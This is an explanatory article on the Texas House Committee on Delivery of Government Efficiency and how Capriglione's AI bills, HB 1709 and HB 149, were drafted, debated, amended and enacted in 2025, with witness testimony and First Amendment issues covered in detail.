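# The Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency and the AI bills of 2025

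## The committee, its members and the first Texas AI bill

The Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency was a standing committee of the Texas House of Representatives in the 89th Legislature, whose regular session ran from January to June 2025. It dealt with how state agencies are run and with artificial intelligence. Its chair was Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake in the Dallas–Fort Worth suburbs, who also authored House Bill 149 (HB 149), the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. The committee took testimony on the bill in spring 2025 and rewrote it before the full House voted on it. The act took effect on 1 January 2026.

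### How the House set up the committee

The House adopted HR 4, the resolution containing its rules for the session, on 23 January 2025, according to the House Research Organization's *How a bill becomes law* (2025). Those rules created the committee. President Trump had signed the order establishing the federal Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, three days earlier, as Fox 4's *Texas House wants to form DOGE committee to research governmental efficiency* noted before the House voted on the Texas proposal. The Texas committee used the same initials and some of the same rhetoric. House Speaker Dustin Burrows said in a floor statement that its purpose was to "reduce the size and scope of the government", according to the San Antonio Current's *Texas House establishes own DOGE to reduce the size and scope*.

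The committee did not have the powers of Elon Musk's federal operation, which had fired more than 30,000 people by early March. A House committee hears bills, votes on them and makes recommendations. In The Texas Tribune's *Texas' DOGE committee takes inspiration from Elon Musk's federal operation* (2025), Capriglione acknowledged that the committee "doesn't have the authority to go and terminate employees", though members could recommend funding cuts that would lead agencies to shed staff. Members disagreed about how closely the committee should resemble the federal operation. David Cook, a Republican, expected the two bodies to have similar goals. Ana-María Rodríguez Ramos, a Democrat, called the federal effort "completely terrifying" and promised to fight any copy of it in Texas.

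Rule 3, section 7 of HR 4 lists the committee's fourteen areas of jurisdiction, which matter much more for AI policy than its name. The text, available as LegiScan's *TX HR4*, begins with the organization of state agencies, wasteful services, agency rulemaking and open records. It then covers state agencies' own use of AI, "the uses of artificial intelligence and emerging technology" in general, and the application of AI in employment, health care, security and transportation. Privacy, identity theft and cybersecurity have their own entries. The last item puts three agencies under the committee: the Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency; the Sunset Advisory Commission, which reviews whether other agencies should continue to exist; and the Texas Space Commission. The general entries on AI gave the committee a stronger claim to a bill regulating private companies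 than it would have had with authority only over government computers.

### The select committee of 2024

Those entries came from an earlier committee. The Texas House's *Synopsis of Proposed Changes to the House Rules of Procedure* lists the jurisdiction of the House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies among those the new committee inherited. Dade Phelan, Burrows's predecessor as speaker, had formed the five-member select committee on 2 April 2024 with Capriglione as chair. Its charge was to examine how public and private bodies use AI and to recommend legislation. The charge already named employment, health care, security and transportation, the same four sectors as in HR 4.

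The select committee held its first hearing on 29 April 2024 and published a report by 16 May. Over five and a half hours, it heard from a computer scientist, military officers, election specialists, a cybersecurity expert, and industry and advocacy groups. Staff used a language model to summarize the transcripts for the Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technologies' *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024), and cloned the members' voices for the introductory remarks. The report relays the witnesses' recommendations but expressly endorses none of them, so it is weak evidence of what the members themselves wanted in a law. Still, the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) cited the select committee at the start of its case for HB 149.

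Of the five members, only Capriglione moved on to the new committee, and he was the obvious choice to chair it. He had carried the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act in 2023, and LexBlog's *Texas House Speaker Creates Select Committee on AI and Emerging Technologies* (2024) described him as the House's leader on technology and a co-chair of the state's AI Advisory Council. He had also filed the session's main AI bill by the time Burrows assigned committee seats on 13 February 2025.

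### Members, first hearing and workload

The committee had eight Republicans and five Democrats. Texas Policy Research's *Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency* lists the members and their home towns. The Republicans were Capriglione, Daniel Alders of Tyler, Briscoe Cain of Deer Park, David Cook of Mansfield, Pat Curry of Waco, Mike Olcott of Aledo, Tony Tinderholt of Arlington and Ellen Troxclair of Lakeway. The Democrats were vice chair Salman Bhojani of Euless, Rhetta Bowers of Rowlett, Liz Campos of San Antonio, Linda Garcia of Mesquite and Rodríguez Ramos of Richardson. Eight of the thirteen, including the chair and vice chair, came from North Texas, according to Axios' *Texas tries its own, bipartisan version of DOGE* (2025).

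HR 4 reserved every committee chair for the majority party and barred that party's members from serving as vice chairs, so Bhojani's post as vice chair was less of a bipartisan gesture than it looks. The same rules gave vice chairs some leverage. A chair had to consult the vice chair on scheduling, invite the witnesses the vice chair designated, and promptly schedule hearings on the measures the vice chair picked.

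The first hearing, on 5 March 2025, was about state agencies rather than AI. According to the Texas House (2025) minutes, Capriglione opened it at 11:42 a.m. and adjourned at 11:40 p.m. Twelve members answered the opening roll call, and Troxclair arrived afterwards. Capriglione promised to use a scalpel at some times and a sledgehammer at others, but the questioning was milder than that. Tinderholt asked the director of the Sunset Advisory Commission how often it recommends closing an agency, and was told it had done so eight times in twelve years. Rodríguez Ramos wanted the committee to look for waste in Operation Lone Star, the state's border security program. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas version of DOGE got to work at Capitol* concluded that the committee would focus on rules, contracts and property before turning to the state workforce.

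Bills soon took up most of the committee's time. It met 24 times during the session, received 172 bills and voted out 79, according to Texas Policy Research's *House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency*. In *Texas DOGE Committee*, Treon counts 57 technology bills among the 172. The committee's 46 percent approval rate was not unusual. In the 2023 session, House committees approved about 40 percent of House bills and 77 percent of Senate bills, and this committee received both.

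### How a Texas bill moves

After a member files a bill, the speaker refers it to a committee, which usually holds a public hearing. Witnesses register for the bill, against it or neutrally "on" it, and state employees who appear in an official capacity testify only "on" it. The committee can then amend the text or adopt a committee substitute, a complete replacement on the same subject. If a majority of the committee votes to report the bill, it goes to the full House, with any substitute replacing the original. The House debates and votes on the bill at second reading and votes again at third reading. If the bill passes, it goes to the Senate for committee and floor votes there. If the Senate changes the text, the House must decide whether to concur. Once both chambers agree, the governor can sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without signing it, as the flow chart by Texas Policy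 Research (2024) shows.

The legislature holds its regular session only in odd-numbered years, and members can file ordinary bills freely only during the first 60 days, which in 2025 ended on 14 March. After that, they need a four-fifths vote to file one.

### HB 1709

Capriglione had begun well before that deadline. As chair of the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus, he emailed a 41-page draft to interested parties ahead of the session, according to Government Technology's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft*. On 23 December 2024 he filed a revised version as HB 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. The bill regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning any system that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A consequential decision was one with a material or legal effect on a person's access to, or terms for, things such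 as a job, a loan, housing, insurance, medical care, schooling or parole. The bill defined "substantial factor" narrowly. The decision-maker had to consider the system's output, and that output had to be likely to alter the outcome and weigh more heavily than any other factor.

Developers, distributors and deployers of such systems had different duties, but all had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The bill defined this as discrimination that state or federal law already forbids.

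A developer, the company that builds a system or substantially modifies one, had to give each deployer a written "High-Risk Report" before handing the system over. The report covered proper and improper uses, known limitations, performance metrics, foreseeable risks of discrimination, a summary of the training data and how that data was governed. After a substantial modification, the developer had 30 days to supply updated information. A developer with reason to believe that its system broke the rules had to correct it immediately, withdrawing or recalling it if necessary. A developer that knew or should have known of a risk of discrimination, unlawful use of personal data or manipulation had to investigate and write to the attorney general. Developers of generative AI also had to keep detailed records of their training data.

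Distributors, who make someone else's system available commercially, had the lightest duties, which were to withdraw a system from the market on learning that it did not comply and to tell the developer and, where applicable, the deployers.

Deployers, the businesses that put a system to use, had most of the recurring duties. They had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any substantial modification, and keep the records for at least three years after a system's final deployment. They had to suspend any system that broke the rules and, if a system had caused discrimination, notify the affected consumers and one of three state bodies: a state regulator, the attorney general or a new AI council. Both deployers and developers needed a risk management policy, and whichever of them offered a system to consumers had to tell people that they were dealing with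 AI, what decisions it might make about them and which factors those decisions would be based on. Consumers could appeal a harmful decision and demand an explanation.

The bill also banned certain uses of AI, whether or not they were high-risk, including social scoring, subliminal manipulation and identifying individuals from images gathered online. It banned any system "capable of producing" child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The attorney general would enforce the bill, with fines of up to $200,000 per violation and up to $40,000 a day for continuing violations, but a company would first have 30 days to fix the problem and avoid a lawsuit. The bill gave individuals no right to sue over violations. It also offered companies a regulatory sandbox, where they could test AI systems for up to 36 months with some rules waived.

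Much of this resembled the Colorado AI Act of 2024, the first comprehensive state AI law. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, that act placed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems and required annual impact assessments. These were also the two central requirements of HB 1709. On 14 May 2026, before the Colorado act took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that contains neither. The replacement will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

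### The objections

A free-market coalition objected mainly to the proposal's similarity to Colorado's law in a letter to Texas representatives, which the think tank R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*. The 24 signatories included Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform and officers of Americans for Prosperity, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the National Taxpayers Union. They called the proposal a "blue-state model" and noted that Polis had voiced concerns as soon as Colorado enacted its law. They argued that compliance costs would drive investment out of Texas, burden small firms to the benefit of "Big Tech", and make the state unwelcoming to open-source projects. They preferred Utah's lighter approach, which was based on transparency.

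The coalition was writing about the draft, before Capriglione filed HB 1709, and some of its complaints apply to the filed bill better than others. The complaint about small firms hardly applies, because HB 1709 exempted every small business as defined by the federal Small Business Administration. The open-source complaint is stronger. The bill exempted developers who published their models only if they had taken reasonable steps to ensure that nobody could use the system for high-risk purposes without substantially modifying it, and it is hard to see how the maker of a general-purpose model could promise that. The signatories gave no cost figures, but the bill imposed enough duties to make their worry about cost reasonable.

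Other critics objected to particular provisions. Meyer (2025), in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, quoted Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from Alphabet and Microsoft, who objected that anti-discrimination law already covers AI. That is true. HB 1709 added a duty to look in advance for existing kinds of discrimination and created no new kind. Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, warned that leading language models undergo substantial modification almost monthly, so companies would constantly be rewriting their compliance documents. This probably overstates the burden, because a modification counted only if it was deliberate and reasonably increased the risk of algorithmic discrimination. A company would still have had to check whether each update met those conditions.

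Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who had testified before the select committee in 2024, thought the bill was too weak. The earlier draft had covered systems that were a "contributing factor" in a decision, but the bill required them to be a "substantial factor." Scherer told Meyer that a company could escape the law under this test by having a person rubber-stamp whatever the algorithm recommended. The loophole looks real, because the law would apply only if the system outweighed every other factor.

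### HB 149 as filed

Capriglione's fellow Republicans lost enthusiasm for the bill in February. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that favors AI disclosure rules, attributed this to lobbying by technology companies newly allied with the Trump administration, in *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025). Capriglione responded on 14 March, the last day for ordinary filing, with a narrower bill under the same title. The original bill, HB 1709, went to his committee that day, and the committee never reported it out.

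The filed version of HB 149, the second version of Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, had no "high-risk" category and no impact assessments, and only government agencies had to tell people that they were dealing with AI. Most of the remaining provisions were prohibitions that depended on intent. Nobody could intentionally develop or deploy AI to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or develop or deploy it with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Disparate impact, a worse outcome for a protected group whether or not anyone meant it, was not enough on its own to prove that intent. The deepfake ban now covered only systems whose "sole intent" was to produce or distribute such material, and the bans on social scoring and biometric identification applied only to government. A new political viewpoint clause forbade using AI to limit people's expression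 because of their political beliefs, and barred online services from using AI to block or demote users over political speech. Consumers could still appeal harmful AI decisions, including those made by private companies. The cure period doubled to 60 days, and the fine for a curable violation fell from at least $50,000 to between $10,000 and $12,000. DIR would run the sandbox and house the AI council, which lost its power to make rules. The bill also dropped the small-business exemption and moved the effective date from 1 September 2025 to 1 January 2026.

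## What witnesses said about HB 149

The committee heard testimony on HB 149 on 26 March 2025, twelve days after Capriglione filed it. Of the seven people who testified, three supported the bill, one opposed it and three were neutral. The neutral witnesses all represented trade groups whose members would have to comply with the law.

### The hearing of 26 March 2025

HB 149 was the last of eleven bills on the day's agenda. According to the Texas House of Representatives (2025) minutes, Capriglione opened the meeting at 11:50 a.m. and adjourned it at 8:24 p.m. Bhojani, the vice chair, presided while Capriglione presented his own three bills. The committee left all eleven bills pending after testimony, so the lack of a vote on HB 149 did not indicate a problem with it.

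Capriglione offered no committee substitute for HB 149 that day, so the witnesses were discussing the filed version. At least one group, a health technology association called the Texas e-Health Alliance, knew that a substitute was being prepared and wrote to the committee that it looked forward to reviewing it.

According to the Texas House of Representatives' *Witness List HB 149* (2025), David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank in Austin, testified for the bill, as did Tanner Jones of the advocacy group Cicero Action and Haseeb Abdullah, who spoke for himself. James Czerniawski of Americans for Prosperity testified against it. The neutral witnesses were Renzo Soto of TechNet, which represents technology companies, Glenn Hamer of the Texas Association of Business and Albert Betts of the Insurance Council of Texas. Several others registered a position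 without speaking. The City of Dallas supported the bill, while the Dallas Regional Chamber and three DIR officials, who could not take a side because they were state employees, registered as neutral.

The minutes do not record members' questions. An unsigned summary, LegiPlex's *House Delivery of Government Efficiency Committee Mar 26th, 2025* (2025), reports that some members, whom it does not name, had concerns about the political viewpoint clause and about local preemption. Dallas supported the bill even though the preemption provision would have overridden any local ordinance, rule or resolution on the use of AI, which a court could have read to include a city's limits on its own police department.

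### The case for the bill

Dunmoyer argued mainly that a law with clear limits would be good for business. He said in The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* that the bill "provides what the industry has asked for", meaning clear rules and protection from a "litigious hellscape". He wanted the state to set those rules before AI spread much further, and said the bill sought "compliance rather than punishment". When the House passed the bill in April, the Texas Public Policy Foundation's *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149 Out of the Texas House* praised it on similar grounds and also cited the regulatory sandbox as a benefit.

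The Insights Association, a trade group for market researchers with more than 370 members in Texas, supported the bill in writing. Its chief executive, Melanie Courtright, would have preferred federal regulation, but she called HB 149 a "sensible, measured approach" because it was aimed at "knowingly criminal or abusive behavior" (Texas House of Representatives, *Compilation of Public Comments*, 2025). She also liked the sandbox, which would give companies and regulators time to learn about the technology. She feared regulation based on Europe's precautionary principle, under which governments restrict a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm.

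The filed version gave companies a good deal of protection. Besides the 60-day cure period, it contained a defense for companies that found and fixed a violation themselves through user feedback, adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) or internal review. Companies could also ask a court to declare that they had not broken the law. Supporters' promise of certainty was weaker, because the bill's wording left some important questions open, including what counted as intent.

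### The political viewpoint clause

Czerniawski, the only witness against the bill, liked much of it. Officers of Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, had signed the coalition letter attacking Capriglione's earlier draft. In his written testimony, Czerniawski (2025) thanked Capriglione for removing "many onerous and problematic provisions" and approved of the new focus on government use of AI. He still asked the committee to stop the bill, mainly because of the political viewpoint clause.

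Part of that clause barred anyone from developing or deploying AI in a way that intentionally limited people's expression solely because of their political beliefs, opinions or affiliation. The rest barred interactive computer services, which include social media sites, from using AI to block, ban, demonetize, "de-boost" or otherwise discriminate against users over their political speech, even if a human supervised the decision. The clause made exceptions for illegal speech, credible threats, obscenity, unlawful deepfakes and violations of intellectual property. It made none for misinformation or for harassment that is offensive but legal, both of which platforms often remove.

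Czerniawski argued that the clause made political viewpoint a protected class, like race or religion, and so infringed private companies' First Amendment rights. He also called the bill inconsistent, because under another section disparate impact alone could not prove an intent to discriminate. That complaint is weak, because both provisions were about intentional conduct and did not contradict each other. His stronger objection was that the ban on moderation conflicted with the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, and that Texas taxpayers would have to pay to defend the ban.

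*Moody* concerned two state laws passed in 2021. Texas's HB 20 prohibited the largest social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint they expressed, and Florida had a similar law. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, asked courts to block both laws entirely rather than in particular applications. One federal appeals court upheld the Texas law, and another blocked most of Florida's. The Supreme Court set aside both rulings and sent the cases back, without striking down HB 20, because neither court had examined the full range of services and activities the laws covered.

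The Court explained how the lower courts should treat the laws' central applications. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform makes editorial choices when it selects and orders posts in a feed such as Facebook's News Feed. The First Amendment protects those choices much as it protects a newspaper's. Texas had defended HB 20 as a way to correct the balance of views on the platforms, but the majority held that a state may not interfere with private speech for that purpose.

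This reasoning was a serious problem for HB 149, because a company's rule against certain posts is still its editorial choice even when software enforces it. NetChoice made the same objection in its testimony to the committee, calling the bill an attempt to "re-litigate" HB 20.

*Moody* left some room for argument. The majority did not decide how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool determine what that means. The Texas clause also covered "debanking", which is hard to describe as editing. And it instructed courts to read it consistently with the Constitution and with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from many lawsuits over content and moderation. A judge might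 therefore have narrowed the clause instead of striking it down, but the state would have had to go to court to learn which.

Czerniawski suggested that lawmakers worried about online censorship should restrain government instead. He cited *Murthy v. Missouri*, another Supreme Court case from 2024, about federal officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts. The case gives him less support than he implied, because the Court ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was unlawful. He also pointed to President Trump's executive order against federal censorship as a better model.

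For AI policy more generally, Czerniawski recommended the "right to compute" bills in Montana and New Hampshire, which require any government restriction on computing to be narrowly tailored. He also recommended Utah's sandbox, a program for testing AI under relaxed rules. HB 149, which he opposed, already had a sandbox much like Utah's.

### What counts as intent

NetChoice's other main objection was that the bill's "unclear definition of 'intent'" would make developers and deployers liable for illegal outputs that users had prompted. If a user coaxed a chatbot into encouraging violence, the chatbot's maker would be safe on an ordinary reading of the filed version, which banned only systems "intentionally developed or deployed" for that purpose. But the bill did not define intent, and some of its sections were badly drafted.

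NetChoice had a fair point about two sections. Under the section on deception, an AI system "shall not intentionally use" deceptive trade practices, which attributed intent to the software and left unclear whose state of mind a court should examine. The ban on child sexual abuse material and unlawful deepfakes required a "sole intent" to produce or distribute them, but listed factors for judging a system's "primary purpose or function", which is a looser test.

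The Business Software Alliance, whose members sell software to other businesses, may have had a related worry. Its representative, Holly Deshields, asked the committee to consider how the prohibited uses would affect companies "along the AI value chain" and promised to send details later. Often one company builds a model, another puts it into a product and a third uses the product, and the bans did not specify how one company's intent would affect the others.

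NetChoice also objected that HB 149 would add to a patchwork of state laws while the Trump administration was still working on federal policy. This argument was somewhat persuasive against HB 1709, which would have required reports and annual assessments that companies might have had to prepare differently for each state. It is less persuasive against HB 149's bans on deliberate discrimination and incitement to suicide, because few companies need to do those things in any state.

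### What the health technology group wanted

Nora Cox, chief executive of the Texas e-Health Alliance, made the most detailed requests. The alliance was neutral on the bill, thought it was "evolving in a positive direction" and asked about three provisions.

Cox wanted a definition of "government agency". The filed version required government agencies to tell consumers when they were interacting with AI, but did not make clear whether local governments counted, so public hospitals could not tell whether they had to comply. The alliance proposed a definition limited to state executive agencies, public universities and the state's higher courts. This would have excluded county-run hospitals but probably still covered those run by state universities.

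Cox also requested changes to how patients would learn that AI was involved in their care. The filed version allowed health care disclosures "through entry waiver forms", a term Cox said was not in common use in health care. The wording also made no allowance for emergencies or for patients, such as children, who need someone to act for them. Cox proposed that providers give the disclosure to the patient or a personal representative by the date of the first service, separately or with the usual privacy notice. In an emergency, they could give it as soon as practicable afterwards.

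Finally, the alliance questioned why companies in the sandbox had to report every quarter. A company that stayed the full 36 months would have had to file about twelve reports.

### Consumer groups and enforcement

No consumer or digital-rights organization was on the House witness list or had a comment in the committee's compilation. The absent groups included EFF-Austin, a local digital-rights group; Texas Appleseed, a public-interest group whose work includes consumer finance; and Matt Scherer's Center for Democracy and Technology.

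The Senate Research Center wrote that witnesses before the two House committees had pointed out that AI systems may compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make mistakes that hurt consumers. But the written comments from 26 March were mostly about burdens on companies and health care providers, so the concerns about consumers probably came more from the select committee's witnesses the year before.

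After both chambers had passed HB 149, EFF-Austin's president, Kevin Welch, told The Texas Tribune that he liked its focus on "real harms and not hypothetical sci-fi scenarios". But he objected that people could not sue companies that violated their rights under the bill, and said citizens must be able to bring lawsuits "if we really want to give these laws teeth". The filed version had given enforcement to the attorney general without mentioning private lawsuits. The House committee substitute explicitly ruled them out, according to *AI Regulatory Legislation Clears House Committee*, published by the Texas Civil Justice League. The league, a business coalition that lobbies to limit civil lawsuits, welcomed the change.

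Dunmoyer answered Welch by pointing to the attorney general, whom he called "a new sheriff in Texas' digital town". Texans would be able to file complaints online, and the attorney general could then demand information from the company. The bill was also expected to pay for 20 new state employees, twelve of them in the attorney general's office. This was a real enforcement system, but it would do little for the person who complained, because the filed version let the attorney general seek fines and court orders but did not provide compensation for anyone. A victim of discrimination could still sue under existing civil rights law, so the lack of a private right of action mattered most where the bill prohibited something new.

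The Civil Justice League, which was on neither chamber's witness list, thought HB 149 would give the attorney general too much power. It wanted an agency to write rules with businesses' help and handle violations through the usual administrative process. In its post *AI Legislation Heads for Senate Floor*, the league predicted that the bill would lead to "no rules, just one-off lawsuits" against unpopular companies. It gave the example of an employer whose software rejects a job applicant for belonging to a group whose beliefs conflict with the employer's. The league argued that an ambitious attorney general could call this a violation of the applicant's civil rights.

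The league conceded that its concern might be exaggerated. Its legal reasoning is also shaky, because the First Amendment restrains governments rather than private employers. But the political viewpoint clause made the example more plausible, because the filed version also banned AI that intentionally infringed a person's freedom of association. The league was right that lawsuits are a slow way to find out what a vague law means.

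It also raised a concern about Texas businesses that use AI made by foreign companies. If Texas courts had no jurisdiction over the developer, the local business could face the attorney general alone and have little chance of recovering its losses. But most of the bans required intent, so a hospital or shop that bought a foreign product in good faith would have had a strong defense.

### The Senate hearing of 1 May 2025

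The House passed HB 149 on 23 April, and the Senate Committee on Business and Commerce took it up on 1 May. Charles Schwertner, a Republican from Georgetown, chaired that committee and sponsored the bill in the Senate. The Texas Senate's *Witness List HB 149* (2025) shows that this time nobody testified or registered against it. Americans for Prosperity had moved from opposed to neutral and did not testify. The group had not won its main demand by then, since the House committee substitute had kept a political viewpoint clause.

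Dunmoyer testified in favor again. He said Texas had spent years developing the bill, while other states had legislated too fast and were losing businesses as a result. The Dallas Express reported the remark but mentioned no business that had left. The other supporting witness was Dominic Cruciani, a Houston litigation attorney. According to the Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Houston LLC Chair Dominic Cruciani Testifies in Support of HB 149*, he compared AI development in Texas to the Wild West and said HB 149 would install a new sheriff.

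TechNet and the Texas Association of Business remained neutral. Hamer, the association's president, told senators that Texas was already becoming a world leader in AI.

Ann Baddour of Texas Appleseed, a consumer group, was also neutral on the bill, but she doubted that the state could supervise companies in the sandbox closely enough. She warned that harmful practices might be hard to see "until after they've had negative impacts" and suggested giving the new AI council the authority to examine what the companies were doing. This would have pushed the bill in the opposite direction from the e-Health Alliance's question about quarterly reports. Baddour's concern seems more serious, because a company's own reports may leave out problems it has missed or would rather not disclose.

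Petrus Wassdorf of Clearview AI testified as a neutral witness too. Clearview sells facial recognition to police forces and other agencies, using a database of billions of photographs collected from the internet. The filed version of the bill prohibited government entities from using AI built on biometric data and images gathered online to identify a specific person, if doing so would infringe the person's legal rights. Under that version, people did not consent to such use merely because their pictures were publicly available. The ban did not apply to commercial systems or to other government purposes, so its effect on Clearview's police business would have depended on when a search infringes someone's rights. The Senate committee left the bill pending at the end of the hearing.

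## How HB 149 changed before it became law

HB 149 changed considerably before it passed, although it never came close to failing. No more than 17 members voted against it at any stage, in a House of 150. A committee in each chamber rewrote the text, and members then adopted five floor amendments, two in the House and three in the Senate, as LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) shows.

The committee voted on 2 April 2025, a week after its hearing. According to the minutes of the Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency (2025), Bhojani offered the committee substitute, the members adopted it without objection, and all thirteen voted for the bill. The full House gave it preliminary approval on 22 April by 137 votes to 10. Two of the ten, Cain and Olcott, had voted for the bill in committee. The others were Ashby, Canales, Harrison, Little, Lowe, Lozano, Luther and Money. The Texas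 House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2025) contains no explanation from any of them. The House gave the bill final passage on 23 April by 146 votes to 3.

The Senate Committee on Business and Commerce approved its own substitute 11–0 on 20 May, and the Senate passed the bill 31–0 on 23 May. The House accepted the Senate's changes on 30 May by 121 votes to 17, according to LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025). Fourteen more members voted no than on final passage in April, but the totals don't show which of the Senate's changes, if any, they disliked. Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on 22 June.

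### The political viewpoint clause

The committee substitute weakened the political viewpoint clause by limiting the ban on moderating political speech to intentional acts and exempting speech that violated a company's publicly available terms of service. The exemption removed most of the clause's force against social media companies. A platform whose published rules banned misinformation could have kept using AI to delete it, whatever the poster's politics. The clause would still have applied to a company that suppressed posts for political reasons its published rules did not cover.

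This version lasted less than three weeks. On 22 April, Capriglione offered a floor amendment that replaced the whole clause, more than a page of text, with one sentence. It prohibited anyone from developing or deploying an AI system with the "sole intent" of impairing a person's rights under the US Constitution. The Texas House adopted the amendment 147–0.

Americans for Prosperity had therefore won its main demand before the Senate hearing on 1 May, which may be why the group went from opposing the bill to being neutral on it. No reason for the amendment appears in the journal, so it is unclear whether the testimony against the clause persuaded Capriglione.

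The replacement is unlikely to restrict private companies much. The First Amendment restrains governments, so a private platform that deletes a post generally does not infringe anyone's constitutional rights. A company with any other motive, such as keeping its advertisers, would also lack the "sole intent" that the section requires. On the Senate floor, Schwertner amended the section to specify that it does not "create or expand any right" under the Constitution, which makes it harder to argue that the act extended constitutional rights to disputes with private companies.

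### Discrimination

The rule on discrimination, including its limit on disparate impact, hardly changed for most companies after the bill was filed. If an employer's hiring software rejects far more older applicants than younger ones, the employer has not broken this rule unless someone intended unlawful discrimination. The rejection figures could still support a case alongside other evidence, such as internal emails. The limit on disparate impact applies only to this section of the act, so it does not weaken claims under other civil rights laws.

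The committee substitute exempted insurers, and developers whose AI they use, when they provide insurance services and are already subject to insurance laws on unfair discrimination or unfair practices. The Insurance Council of Texas had testified a week earlier, but that does not show that it asked for the exemption. The Senate committee then added a clause under which a federally insured financial institution complies with the discrimination section if it complies with all federal and state banking laws.

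Insurers can keep their protection more easily than banks can, because an insurer only has to be subject to the insurance laws, while a bank has to obey the banking laws.

### What consumers lost and kept

The House committee's substitute hurt consumers most by deleting their right to appeal harmful AI decisions and their right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The committee listed the deletions in its bill analysis without giving a reason, and neither chamber restored the rights.

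The right of appeal was badly drafted because the filed version did not specify who would hear an appeal or what that person could order. The right to an explanation was more useful because it put a clear duty on the deployer and could have helped people find out whether they had a claim under another law.

The substitute also dropped the ban on AI systems that intentionally use deceptive trade practices. This mattered less because Texas's existing law on deceptive practices remained in force.

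The bill still required government agencies to tell consumers when they are dealing with an agency's AI. The agency must say so in plain language, even when the use of AI is obvious, and may use a link to another web page. The rules for health care changed twice. The House committee replaced the filed version's "entry waiver forms" with waivers or forms that a patient signs at the start of service. The Senate committee then wrote a rule very close to the one Nora Cox had proposed for the Texas e-Health Alliance, including the exception for emergencies, although the Senate Research Center does not credit the alliance in its analysis.

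Cox had also wanted to know which public bodies had to comply. Another of Schwertner's floor amendments defined "governmental entity" to include state and local bodies but not hospital districts or public universities. But the disclosure rule in the enrolled bill applies to a "governmental agency", which the act does not define. A court would probably give the two terms the same meaning.

It is also unclear whether private doctors must tell patients about AI. The Senate put the duty on "the provider" without limiting it to public providers, but the required disclosure is the one government agencies must give.

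### Intent and liability

NetChoice had complained that the bill did not define intent, and no later version did. The committee substitute corrected the bans so that they applied to people who develop or deploy AI rather than to the software itself. It also protected defendants from liability if another person used their system in a prohibited way, which largely addressed NetChoice's concern about users who get a chatbot to produce illegal output.

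The substitute also broadened the defense for companies that find their own violations. The filed version required a company to discover the problem and cure it. The enrolled version drops the requirement to cure from the defense and protects a defendant that "discovers a violation" through feedback, testing or state guidelines, or through an internal review if the company substantially complies with a recognized risk management framework. Read literally, this would let a company learn of a violation from an outsider's complaint, do nothing and escape liability, though a judge might well resist that reading.

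The House also added a ban on chatbots that describe sexual conduct while imitating a child. The ban almost certainly came from Capriglione's second amendment, which he offered on 23 April and the House adopted 147–0, because the committee's bill analysis does not mention it and his amendment of 22 April dealt only with the political viewpoint clause. The House version covered any system "capable of" such conversations, which could include many general-purpose chatbots. The Senate committee narrowed it to systems that engage in them. In a civil case, the state must still prove that the developer acted intentionally, but not with the "sole intent" required for systems that produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes.

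### Enforcement and penalties

The filed version let the attorney general impose fines directly. The committee substitute required a lawsuit and had a court decide whether a violation was curable. It also ruled out a private right of action and made the attorney general the only enforcer, except for state agencies that license people or businesses. If a court has found a violation and the attorney general recommends further action, the agency can suspend or revoke the violator's license and impose a penalty of up to $100,000.

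After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand that a company describe an AI system's purpose, inputs, outputs and safeguards. The House committee had removed the term "high-level" from the bill's wording on these descriptions. The Senate committee restored it, so companies can answer in general terms, though the attorney general can still request other documents that are reasonably necessary.

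The Senate committee also deleted a requirement, found in both House versions, that a company that fixed a violation notify the AI council and, if technically feasible, the consumer who reported it. A person who complains may therefore never hear from the company about the outcome. Some people may not be able to complain at all, because the act's definition of "consumer" excludes anyone acting in an employment context. This could shut out a rejected job applicant, even though the discrimination ban covers hiring. The attorney general had until 1 September 2026, eight months after the act took effect, to put the complaint system online.

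The penalty amounts did not change after the bill was filed. If the attorney general notifies a landlord on 1 March that its tenant-screening software violates the discrimination ban, the attorney general cannot sue before 30 April, the 60th day after the notice. If the landlord fixes the violation before then, makes any necessary policy changes and sends a written statement with supporting documents, the attorney general cannot sue over it.

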